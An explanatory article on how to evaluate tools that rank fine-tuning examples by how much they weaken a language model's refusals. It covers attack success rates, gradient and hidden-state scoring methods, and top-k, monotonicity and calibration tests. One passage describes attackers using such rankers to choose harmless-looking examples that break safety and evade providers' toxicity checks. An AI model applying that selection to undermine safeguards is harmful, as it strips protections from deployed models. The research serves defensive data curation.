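# How to test tools that rank training data by safety risk: top-k selection, graded monotonicity and calibration

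## What a data risk ranker is and how its scores are computed

A data risk ranker scores each example in a training dataset by how much training on it is expected to weaken a language model's safety. Sorting the dataset by this score puts the examples expected to do the most damage first. Most of them look harmless, such as a bulleted list of healthy snacks or an arithmetic question. Interest in these tools goes back to 2023, when researchers found that training a chat model on ordinary data can lead it to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse.

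### Fine-tuning and refusal

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and so picks up language and general knowledge. At this point it cannot follow instructions reliably and has no safeguards. Developers then train it on curated instructions and answers, and often on people's preferences between answers. Part of this is safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Researchers call this refusal, and they call a model that reliably refuses such requests an aligned model. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting safeguards as guardrails that later training may weaken.

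The later training is fine-tuning, in which a company trains an aligned model further on its own smaller dataset to make it better at one job. Each example $z$ pairs a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y$ given $x$, so a low loss means the model assigns $y$ a high probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the loss. This objective does not include refusal. If the dataset consists of invoices and their summaries, training rewards only good invoice summaries, and whether the model's refusals persist or weaken is a side effect.

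Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over Alpaca and over Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Training on Alpaca raised the share of requests that got the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Openly harmful data did far more damage, with ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%. But people who train on Alpaca mean no harm and have no particular reason to check whether the model has become less safe.

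Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on five benign datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The choice of dataset made a large difference. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines to explain how to rob a bank. It still declines after training on 1,600 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples it starts writing a numbered plan. GSM8K weakened refusal in only one of the eight models.

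Maths data is not necessarily safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same Llama model became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on the maths dataset GSM8K, though the loss was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data. A dataset's name is therefore a poor guide to its risk, which is one reason to score individual examples.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training, or being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Cao and colleagues tested a version of the first. For each aligned model, they fitted a linear classifier that tells harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier separated the two as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including those that went on to comply with most harmful requests.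 So the fine-tuned models still contain the information that a request is harmful, but they refuse less anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *DataShield*, where they argue that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general.

### Why content filters miss such data, and who wants a ranker

The obvious defence is to screen the training data for harmful content, but filters can miss even openly harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over 100 openly harmful answers, OpenAI's tool flagged 21, Perspective API 17 and Detoxify 27. GPT-4 with a detailed rubric gave all 100 the top harm score, so a better filter can catch this kind of data. But better filtering can't solve the whole problem, because none of the four filters flagged ten examples that only trained the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent.

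Alpaca and Dolly contain little for a filter to find. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed explicitly harmful entries from both datasets, then looked for the remaining examples that did most to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. These were largely lists, bullet points and maths questions, and a filter that rejected all bullet points would be impractical. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Gradient* that the signal must reflect how an example changes the model, whatever the example looks like.

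People who assemble training data can use that signal to decide what to leave out. Reddy and colleagues, most of them at the data-curation company DatologyAI, scored all 939,343 examples in the public Tulu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs, then deleted the riskiest fifth. Fine-tuning services train models on data their customers upload, and then host those models. Zhang and colleagues designed their ranker to screen such uploads before training starts. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents its ranker as an audit tool for use before deployment.

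Attackers can use the same list. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the ranker in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* for red-teaming. The attacker picks the harmless-looking examples that most damage safety and submits them for fine-tuning, and the provider's toxicity checks don't flag them because they contain nothing toxic.

### Attack success rate

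To say that an example weakens safety, one needs a measure of safety. The usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, with a stated judge deciding what counts as harmful. The name comes from security research, where each request is an attempted attack. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a compact formula, which in slightly plainer notation is

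$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\text{the model's answer to }x)=\text{unsafe}\big].$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful test requests and $|H|$ is their number. The term after the summation sign equals 1 if the judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 if not. Cao and colleagues counted about 2 harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 288 requests before fine-tuning (an ASR of 0.7%) and about 170 after one of the Alpaca runs (59%).

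The simplest judge is a keyword match. It searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack, even if the answer is vague, repetitive or beside the point. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.3% with a keyword match, but 65.8% when a language model graded the same answers.

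A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for that purpose.

The third option is a model grader, a general-purpose language model given written instructions for marking answers. He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark answers from 1 to 5, told it to mark down repetitive or overly vague ones, and counted only a 5 as a success. Cao and colleagues had their graders sort answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text, and counted an answer as compliance even if it was partial or came with disclaimers. A half-useful answer would probably raise the ASR under Cao and colleagues' scheme but not under He and colleagues'. Graders can also disagree with each other, though two models from different families agreed on 98.7% of the answers from lightly fine-tuned models, and on 93.3% where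 fine-tuning had changed all the weights and the answers were less fluent. No human checked either model's grades. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which judge and which list of requests were used.

### A score from the text: the reward model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, compared their own score with several earlier ones and wrote all of them out in one notation. The simplest comes from a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to put a number on an answer. Theirs, beaver-7b-unified-cost, outputs a cost that is higher for more harmful content, and the risk score is just that cost:

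$$\mathrm{Risk}_{\mathrm{RM}}(z)=R_\psi(x,y),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The parameters $\theta$ of the model that someone is about to fine-tune do not appear. Every model therefore gets the same ranking, and the score amounts to a content filter with a dial in place of a switch. It can still order examples that a filter would wave through, and whether that order tracks damage to refusals is a matter for experiment.

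### A score from hidden states: LARF

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Texts that the model handles in similar ways tend to have hidden states that point in similar directions. A ranker can therefore use hidden states to check which of two reference sets a training example resembles more. Both sets contain the same few harmful requests, paired with harmful answers in one set and refusals in the other.

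Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), the method of Li and colleagues, begins by choosing the layer at which to compare. They strengthen and weaken each layer in turn by multiplying its weights by slightly more or less than 1, and count how many refusals the altered model gives on a set of harmless requests that tend to trigger mistaken ones. The layer that moves this count the most is the safety-sensitive layer. For Llama 3 it was the 13th, for Qwen2.5 the 18th. They then record the hidden state $r(z)$ at that layer, at the end of each example, and compute

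$$\mathrm{Risk}_{\mathrm{LARF}}(z)=\cos\big(r(z),\bar r_{\mathrm{unsafe}}\big)-\cos\big(r(z),\bar r_{\mathrm{safe}}\big).$$

The vector $\bar r_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$ is the average hidden state of the harmful reference answers, and $\bar r_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is that of the refusals. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so the score, which subtracts one cosine from another, lies between −2 and 2. Both reference sets contain the same requests, so the subtraction largely cancels whatever an example shares with both, such as a topic, and leaves something closer to the difference between complying and refusing.

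Implementations vary in how they compute scores. Wang and colleagues' version of LARF uses inner products instead of the original's cosines, which gives longer vectors more weight. Zhang and colleagues' DataShield computes a single compliance direction from the difference between compliant and refusing answers, then scores each example by its shift along that direction.

### Scores from gradients: Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N

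Hidden states show how a model represents an example. Gradients show how the example would change the model, which is nearer to the thing one wants to know. The gradient $g(z)=\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$ has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way, from $\theta$ to

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g(z),$$

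where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Now pick some other text $z'$, for instance a harmful answer that the model should never give, and ask what this one step on $z$ does to the loss on $z'$. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation to the loss near $\theta$) gives

$$\ell(z';\theta')\approx\ell(z';\theta)+\langle g(z'),\,\theta'-\theta\rangle.$$

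The angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Put in the step from above and rearrange:

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\langle g(z),g(z')\rangle.$$

The left side is the fall in the loss on the harmful answer, so a positive value means the harmful answer has become more likely. The right side can be computed from two gradients, without a training run. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on the harmless-looking example also makes the harmful answer slightly more likely.

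He and colleagues built their ranker on this argument. Wang and colleagues call it Bi-Anchor, after its two fixed points of comparison. One anchor, $g_{\mathrm{harm}}$, is the average gradient over a few harmful answers; ten from a single category, illegal activities, were enough. The other, $g_{\mathrm{safe}}$, is the average over safe answers to the same requests. The score is

$$\mathrm{Risk}_{\mathrm{BA}}(z)=\langle g(z),g_{\mathrm{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle.$$

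In practice they compute the gradients from the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help, and scale them to the same norm, because raw gradients favour short answers. Their hidden-state variant compares examples only with the harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues also rank examples by gradient similarity to unsafe answers. They handle a million examples by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the network and compressing them.

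The Taylor argument is weaker than it looks. It covers one small step from the starting model, but He and colleagues' own fine-tuning runs on 100 selected examples took 25 steps, and the parameters changed after each one. It also considers each example separately, ignoring the rest of the dataset. Finally, it predicts the loss on particular harmful answers, whereas ASR is computed from the answers the model generates. He and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and give it as one of their reasons for adding the safe anchor.

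Guan and colleagues wanted a score that needs no reference answers. They reasoned that an aligned model works within a familiar range of safe text, and that an example far outside this range, even a harmless one, can drag the parameters somewhere unsafe. To find such outliers they set $z'=z$ in the Taylor argument, which gives the effect of a training step on the very example it came from. This self-influence is the squared length of the gradient. Used raw, it picks out very short answers, so they added a term for length:

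$$\mathrm{Risk}_{\mathrm{SIN}}(z)=\log\big(\langle g(z),g(z)\rangle+1\big)+\log\big(|y|+1\big),$$

with $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer. They call the result Self-Inf-N. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the formula ranks examples by (squared gradient length + 1) × (answer length + 1). It measures how hard an example pulls on the parameters and contains nothing about the direction of the pull. That the pull is towards harm is a hypothesis, and the formula cannot check it.

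### A score from parameter movement: SQSD

Wang and colleagues' own method, Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD), also starts from the change that one example would make to the model. SQSD compares this with the total change produced by actually training a model to be harmful or to be safe, whereas Bi-Anchor compares it with gradients on reference answers, which describe a single step.

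To get the danger direction, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original parameters from the new ones. They did this with two sources of unsafe text, Aegis and BeaverTails, which gave two versions of the score. To get the safety direction, they used a dataset of safety preferences and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. As a check, they moved the models' parameters along each direction and measured the safety of the answers. The danger directions made all three models less safe. The safety direction made two of them safer, but on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already very safe, it worked only over a short range.

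During ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B's parameters drifted steadily along the danger directions and hardly moved along the safety direction, while its safety score fell sharply. This motivated the idea that an example that adds more to the drift should be riskier.

The score works on one weight matrix at a time. Wang and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each large weight matrix fixed and trains a small correction to it. For the $m$-th matrix, let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change in the corrected weights after one training step on $z$, let $\hat u_m(z)$ be that change scaled to length 1, and let $\hat V_{\mathrm{danger},m}$ and $\hat V_{\mathrm{safety},m}$ be the matching parts of the two directions, also of length 1. Then

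$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\Big(\langle\hat u_m(z),\hat V_{\mathrm{danger},m}\rangle-\langle\hat u_m(z),\hat V_{\mathrm{safety},m}\rangle\Big).$$

Each inner product is a projection that measures how far the update points along the given direction. The scaling prevents short answers, which have large gradients, from dominating the ranking.

A Taylor argument, run in the other direction, also supports this score. To first order, the projection of an example's update onto the path from the original model to the harmful one is proportional to the drop in that example's loss between the two models. An example scores high when harmful training makes its answer more likely and safety training does not. The approximation is good for short distances, but the harmful model was trained for ten passes over its data, so the argument is a plausible motivation for the score rather than a proof.

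The scores also depend on the model states at which the gradients are taken. Wang and colleagues chose states where safety changes quickly. For the danger term, they used a late checkpoint from a trial fine-tuning run, and for the safety term, they used a point some way along the safety direction. They usually picked the most sensitive checkpoint on their list, but in a few cases they rejected it because its scores did not consistently predict how badly safety degraded. They therefore tuned the score using the same kind of outcome it is supposed to predict in a test, which matters when interpreting the results.

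### Two examples in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two parameters, so each gradient can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The average gradient is (1, 0) for the harmful reference answers and (0.6, 0.8) for the refusals. Both arrows have length 1, and they point in partly similar directions because the harmful answers and refusals respond to the same requests. The ranker has to score two training examples, A and B.

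| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 3) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Gradient scaled to length 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Inner product with harmful anchor | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Inner product with safe anchor | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Bi-Anchor score | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| Self-influence | 25 | 1 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 9 | 99 |
| Self-Inf-N score | 5.56 | 5.30 |

The harmful anchor alone ranks A as riskier, but Bi-Anchor ranks B first. By the Taylor argument, with a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss on the harmful answers by about 0.04 and the loss on the refusals by 0.048, so refusing gains slightly more than complying. A step on B changes both losses less, but both changes favor complying. It lowers the loss on the harmful answers by only 0.006 and raises the loss on the refusals by about 0.003.

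Self-Inf-N ranks A first again because A's gradient is much longer. The products are 26 × 10 = 260 for A and 2 × 100 = 200 for B, but if B's answer were 149 tokens long, its product would be 300 and B would rank first.

SQSD would agree with Bi-Anchor here if each of its directions came from a single training step on the reference answers. An update is a gradient with its sign reversed, so the update and the direction would both be reversed and the signs would cancel. The real directions come from thousands of steps and can point a different way, so the two scores can disagree on real data.

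### Three questions for any score

Finding out whether A or B is the more dangerous example requires training models and counting their harmful answers, because calculating scores can't settle it. The scores are also not attack success rates (ASRs), so a Bi-Anchor score of 0.88 does not mean 88% of any quantity. This doesn't matter for some uses. Reddy and colleagues use their scores only to decide which examples to delete, and say they don't need calibrated estimates. Other uses require more from a score, and those requirements can be stated as three questions.

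Do the examples at the very top of the ranking do harm when a model trains on them?

Does the harm fall steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom?

Do the scores predict how large the harm will be?

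## Choose the test that fits the decision the score will serve

Each of these questions sets a criterion, and a ranker can meet one while failing another. Which criterion matters depends on how people will use the scores. A team that will delete the riskiest fifth of its data needs much less from a ranker than a company that promises an ASR below 10%.

### Three criteria

Suppose we fix the model, the training settings, the test requests, the judge and the number $k$ of training examples. For any set $G$ of $k$ examples, let $H(G)$ be the expected ASR after training on $G$, averaged over seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in a training run). For any score $s$, let $h(s)$ be the expected ASR after training on $k$ examples that all score close to $s$.

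The top-k criterion is that the $k$ highest-ranked examples, $T_k$, do more harm than $k$ random ones, $R_k$:

$$H(T_k)>\mathbb{E}\big[H(R_k)\big].$$

Monotonicity means that harm never rises as rank falls. For any two scores,

$$s>s'\;\Rightarrow\;h(s)\ge h(s').$$

A graded test checks this by splitting the ranked dataset into consecutive bins and training a separate model on each. With five bins, S1 contains the 20% of examples ranked riskiest and S5 the 20% ranked least risky.

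Calibration means that the predicted harm is the harm that occurs. If $p(s)$ is the ASR that a tool predicts for examples with score $s$, then

$$h(s)=p(s)\quad\text{for every }s.$$

Since the rankers' raw scores are not ASRs, someone has to add a rule for turning them into percentages before this criterion applies.

### Which criterion implies which

Suppose a tool's score is its predicted ASR. If the tool is calibrated, examples with a score of 40 lead to an ASR of 40% and examples with a score of 25 lead to 25%, so higher scores go with greater harm. Calibration therefore implies monotonicity, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a tool might predict 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10% for five bins whose real ASRs are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2%, which ranks the bins correctly even though every prediction is five times the real ASR.

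Monotonicity in turn implies that the top of the ranking is, on average, at least as harmful as a random sample. The argument comes from medicine, where a score may decide which patients get a treatment first. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the average benefit among all patients from the average benefit among the top-scoring share $u$. If the expected benefit never falls as the score rises, this difference is never negative for any $u$. Patients outside the top group can expect no more benefit than anyone inside it, so adding them can't raise the average.

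Applying this argument to training data requires the extra assumption that the examples' effects don't interact. We can average benefits across patients because treating one normally doesn't affect the others. But training examples all change the same parameters, so a random mixture could do more harm than the average of its parts. A perfectly monotone ranking might then fail to beat a random sample. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. A tool that predicts the true average for every example is calibrated and never violates monotonicity, but its top $k$ examples are a random $k$.

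The implications also hold only when the criteria are met exactly. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, study scores that companies use to decide which customers to target, and warn that a model can estimate the size of effects well and still order them badly. Suppose a tool predicts ASRs of 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6% and the real ones are 11, 12, 9, 10 and 5%. No prediction is off by more than three points, yet the real ASR rises twice going down the ranking.

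Passing a top-k test implies neither monotonicity nor calibration. Suppose a hypothetical ranker's five bins, S1 to S5, lead to ASRs of 60, 5, 30, 5 and 40%. The ranker easily passes a top-k test because the ASR for S1 is more than twice the 28% average. It also passes a comparison of the two ends, since the spread (the ASR for S1 minus the ASR for S5) is 20 points. But the ranking is poor, because the bin ranked safest is the second most harmful. The table shows how the result changes as the test includes more of the ranking, assuming that mixing bins averages their harm.

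| Share taken from the top | Average ASR of the bins taken | Difference from the overall average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (S1) | 60.0% | +32.0 |
| 40% (S1–S2) | 32.5% | +4.5 |
| 60% (S1–S3) | 31.7% | +3.7 |
| 80% (S1–S4) | 25.0% | −3.0 |

Testing at several cut-offs helps, but a ranker can beat the average at every cut-off and still put some subsets in the wrong order. If S5 had an ASR of 5% instead of 40%, the ranker would beat the average at all four cut-offs, yet ASR would still jump from 5% in S2 to 30% in S3.

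Real rankers produce similar patterns. Wang and colleagues cut a Self-Inf-N ranking of Alpaca examples into fifths, S1 to S5, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each and tested the resulting models on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The attack success rates from S1 to S5 were 86.9, 14.6, 14.6, 63.7 and 81.2%. A test of S1 alone would have made the ranker look excellent because it would have missed the high rates in S4 and S5.

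He et al. found the same problem while building Bi-Anchor. When they ranked Alpaca only by similarity to harmful answers, training on the top 100 examples led to an attack success rate (ASR) of 46.6%, against 13.0% for a random 100. But training on the bottom 100 led to 53.1%. After they added the safe anchor, the bottom 100 led to 3.8%. They found the fault because they had also trained on the bottom of the ranking, which a top-k test doesn't require.

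### Three decisions and what each one needs

Deleting a fixed share of the data only requires the score to place the right examples above the cut-off. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point about a company that will target a fixed proportion of its customers, where the order within the chosen group is irrelevant. Choosing correctly is a stricter condition than beating a random choice. In *The Amenability Framework*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) define a selection as correct when the $k$ chosen customers are exactly the $k$ with the largest effects, and they prove that a correct order gives a correct selection for every $k$.

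The invented ranker selects correctly at 20% but incorrectly at 40%. Deleting S1 lowers the average ASR of the remaining bins from 28% to 20%. Deleting both S1 and S2 lowers it only to 25%, which is worse than deleting S1 alone, because S2 was nearly harmless and S5 is still in the data. Deleting S1 and S5 would have lowered it to 13.3%. So a top-k test supports deletion only if $k$ is close to the number of examples someone will delete.

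Published tests often use a much smaller $k$. He et al. tested the top 100 examples of Alpaca, which has tens of thousands. When Reddy et al. used the Bi-Anchor formula to delete a fifth of Tulu 3, nearly 188,000 examples, the ASR changed by less than three points on each of four models. The larger $k$ isn't the only possible explanation, because the models, reference answers and attack also differed from the original study's. Still, success with the top 100 examples is weak evidence that a score can select 188,000 well.

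A team can also choose a stricter test than its decision requires. If every prediction is five times too high, the team will still delete the same examples as it would with correct predictions. A team that insisted on calibration would need extra training runs and might then reject a ranker that picks the right examples.

Sorting data into accept, review and reject uses the whole ranking. With the invented ranker, a team might reject S1, send S2 and S3 to human reviewers, and accept S4 and S5 for training unread. The reviewed data would have an average ASR of 17.5%, lower than the 22.5% average for the data accepted unread. A top-k test can't catch this mistake because it doesn't measure the data the team will accept.

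If the two cut-offs are permanent, harm only has to fall from one band to the next, and the order within a band doesn't matter. But the cut-offs will probably move. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a company that planned to target 1,000 people and can suddenly afford only 500. A team that loses half its reviewers is in the same position and needs a ranking that is monotone throughout.

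Calibration is the test to use when a service accepts a dataset only if its predicted ASR is below a ceiling. Suppose a fine-tuning service sets the ceiling at 10%, and its tool orders datasets perfectly but predicts half the true ASR. The service will accept a dataset with a predicted ASR of 8% and end up hosting a model with an ASR of 16%. If the tool instead predicts double the true ASR, the service will turn away a customer whose data would have led to an ASR of 6%, because the tool predicts 12%. A graded monotonicity test would pass both tools because it checks only how they order the datasets.

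The size of the harm can also change while the order stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen3-8B on the fifth of Dolly that SQSD ranked riskiest raised the model's ASR to 71.3% at the usual learning rate but only to 13.9% at a smaller one. At both rates, harm fell with each lower-ranked fifth.

A service with a single, permanent ceiling doesn't need full calibration, because the prediction only has to fall on the correct side of that ceiling. If the score is monotone, the service could train on a few datasets with different scores, find the score at which ASR passes 10%, and use it as the cut-off for as long as its model and training settings stay the same.

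Scores need to be accurate in size across their whole range when some data is worth more than other data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a ranking is not enough if treating one customer costs more than treating another. A hospital might keep a rare set of case notes if they add two points to the ASR but give them up if they add twenty. It can't tell which is true from knowing only that the notes are in the riskiest fifth.

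### Does selecting extremes cause "boundary collapse"?

Wang and colleagues object to picking out the riskiest examples. They say earlier methods suffer from "boundary collapse", in which a model trained only on extreme examples learns separate trigger patterns instead of a continuous scale of risk, and so handles examples of intermediate risk poorly. They propose SQSD as a remedy because it gives every example a continuous score.

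Bi-Anchor and LARF are formulas that give any example a continuous score, and neither involves training a model to recognise risk. Their developers score the whole dataset before selecting anything. He and colleagues then took the 100 highest-scoring examples, and Li and colleagues took the top 1,000. Both groups trained models on these extremes only to measure the resulting damage, and never used those models to score data.

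The objection might instead be that the reference answers include only plainly harmful answers and plain refusals. That worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to SQSD, whose danger and safety directions are also extremes.

Wang and colleagues assert the effect in their introduction but report no experiment that isolates it. One could test it by building the score twice, once from extreme reference examples and once from a full range, and comparing how well the two versions order the middle of a dataset. Instead, they divided every method's ranking into fifths and trained on each fifth. They could do this only because the older methods also score every example.

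Their results don't look much like boundary collapse. If only the intermediate examples were the problem, the two ends of each ranking should still be in the right order. They tested 24 rankings on their main list of harmful requests, using two versions of Bi-Anchor, plus Self-Inf-N and LARF, on three models and two datasets. In 10 of these rankings the ends were reversed, with S1 doing less harm than S5, although the difference was under two points in four cases. LARF sometimes ordered the middle well, though. When they trained Qwen3-8B on fifths of its rankings and tested on AdvBench, harm fell from each fifth to the next for both Dolly and Alpaca. Evidently a method can produce a good ranking even if its developers selected and tested only extremes.

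It is fair, though, to make the narrower criticism that the older methods were tested only at the extremes of their rankings. He et al. call the safe anchor essential for "properly rank-sorting data", but they trained only on the top and bottom 100 examples. Li et al. tested only the top and bottom 1,000, which also leaves out most of the dataset. When Wang et al. tested the whole dataset, the older methods' rankings usually broke down somewhere, while SQSD's usually didn't. Testing the extremes is enough for someone who wants to delete the worst 1,000 examples, but not for someone sorting the whole dataset into three bands.

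### When the order is enough

Reddy and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They started from LoRIF, a data attribution method, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. LoRIF corrects its gradient comparisons for curvature (how sharply the loss bends in different directions), but they dropped this correction. They argue that gradient similarity is enough because they only rank examples for removal and don't need to compare scores between models or predict how the loss will change.

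Deletion depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score removes the same examples. But leaving out the curvature correction can change the order. Suppose the gradient of an unsafe answer is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). Their inner products with the unsafe answer's gradient are 2 and 1.5, so the first example ranks higher. If the loss curves four times as sharply in the first direction, the correction divides the first entry of each training gradient by four. The scores become 0.5 and 1.5, and the second example ranks higher. An uncorrected score may therefore not rank the examples as well. Better evidence for leaving out the correction is that deleting the top fifth lowered the ASR of the trained models.

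Research on advertising gives a more general reason to settle for a score that only gets the order right. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare two ways to choose who sees an advert. One estimates the advert's effect on each customer, and the other uses a simple prediction, such as the customer's chance of buying anyway. A campaign may sway only 200 or 300 people in 100,000, so estimates of the effect are very noisy. The simple prediction measures the wrong quantity but is less noisy, and in their advertising data it could rank customers by the advert's effect better than the direct estimates.

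A similar choice arises in ranking training data. Measuring one example's harm directly would require training with and without it, and the difference would probably be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. A proxy score may well order examples better than this direct measurement, even if it gets the size of the harm wrong. However, Fernández-Loría and Loría require the score to rise and fall with whatever makes a customer persuadable, which for a data ranker means whatever makes an example damaging. The Self-Inf-N ranking of Alpaca shows that a plausible score can fail to meet this condition.

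Even with a good ranking, a team still has to decide how much to delete. When Reddy and colleagues tried deleting different shares of the training data for Llama 3.2 1B, deleting 20% gave the lowest ASR, and at 40% the benefit had gone. They had to train models at each share to learn this. With a calibrated score, a team could estimate beforehand where to stop, which is when the predicted harm of the next examples no longer justifies losing them.

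## Test the top of the ranking

Researchers test the top of a ranking in two ways. They can plant known unsafe examples in a clean dataset and count how many the ranker finds. Or they can train a model on the examples the ranker puts at the top and measure how unsafe the model becomes. Planting takes less work because the same labelled dataset can test any number of rankers, but training directly measures the harm the data does to the model.

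### Precision, recall and the area under their curve

To plant examples, a tester mixes a small set $U$ of unsafe examples into a large clean dataset and gives the mixture to the ranker without the labels. The ranker scores everything, and the tester looks at $T_k$, the $k$ highest-ranked examples. Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap U|}{k},\qquad \text{recall at }k=\frac{|T_k\cap U|}{|U|}.$$

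Precision is the share of the top $k$ that is unsafe. Recall is the share of all unsafe examples that are in the top $k$. Accuracy would be misleading here, because if 1% of the data is unsafe, a tool that labels everything safe is 99% accurate.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers every $k$ at once. The tester raises $k$ from 1 to the size of the dataset, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the line. If $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th planted example, counting from the top, a common way to calculate the area is

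$$\mathrm{AUPRC}\approx\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i=1}^{|U|}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

Each term is the precision at the rank of one planted example. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the unsafe share of the data, so about 0.01 if that share is 1%.

Suppose a dataset has ten examples, three of them planted. Ranker A places the planted examples 1st, 3rd and 6th, and ranker B places them 2nd, 3rd and 4th.

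| $k$ | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The area is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72 for A and (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64 for B. A scores higher because its first pick is right. But a team deleting four examples should choose B, which catches all three. When $k$ is known in advance, precision and recall at that $k$ are more useful than the area.

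The number of planted examples also limits both ratios. With 66 planted examples and $k=100$, precision can't exceed 66%, however good the ranker is.

### DATE-LM: refusals as distractors

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for data attribution methods, includes a planting test. Each dataset combines 10,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat with unsafe examples from one of three sources: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench. The ranker gets 10 or 30 separate unsafe examples to use as a reference.

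A harder version adds between 66 and 121 examples that pair a refusal with a harmful request much like the planted ones. Developers include such examples in training data to make models safer, so a team that trusted a ranker that flagged them would delete its own safety data.

The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over the three sources. The first four methods score examples with Llama-3.1-8B. Rep-Sim compares hidden states with those of the unsafe reference examples, and the other three compare gradients. Llama Guard 3 and Wildguard are safety classifiers.

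| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad Sim | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Grad Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Rep-Sim is almost perfect and beats both classifiers when the data contains no refusals, but it falls well behind them when refusals are included. According to Jiao and colleagues, performance drops because refusals resemble the unsafe examples in style, and the attribution methods are very sensitive to that resemblance.

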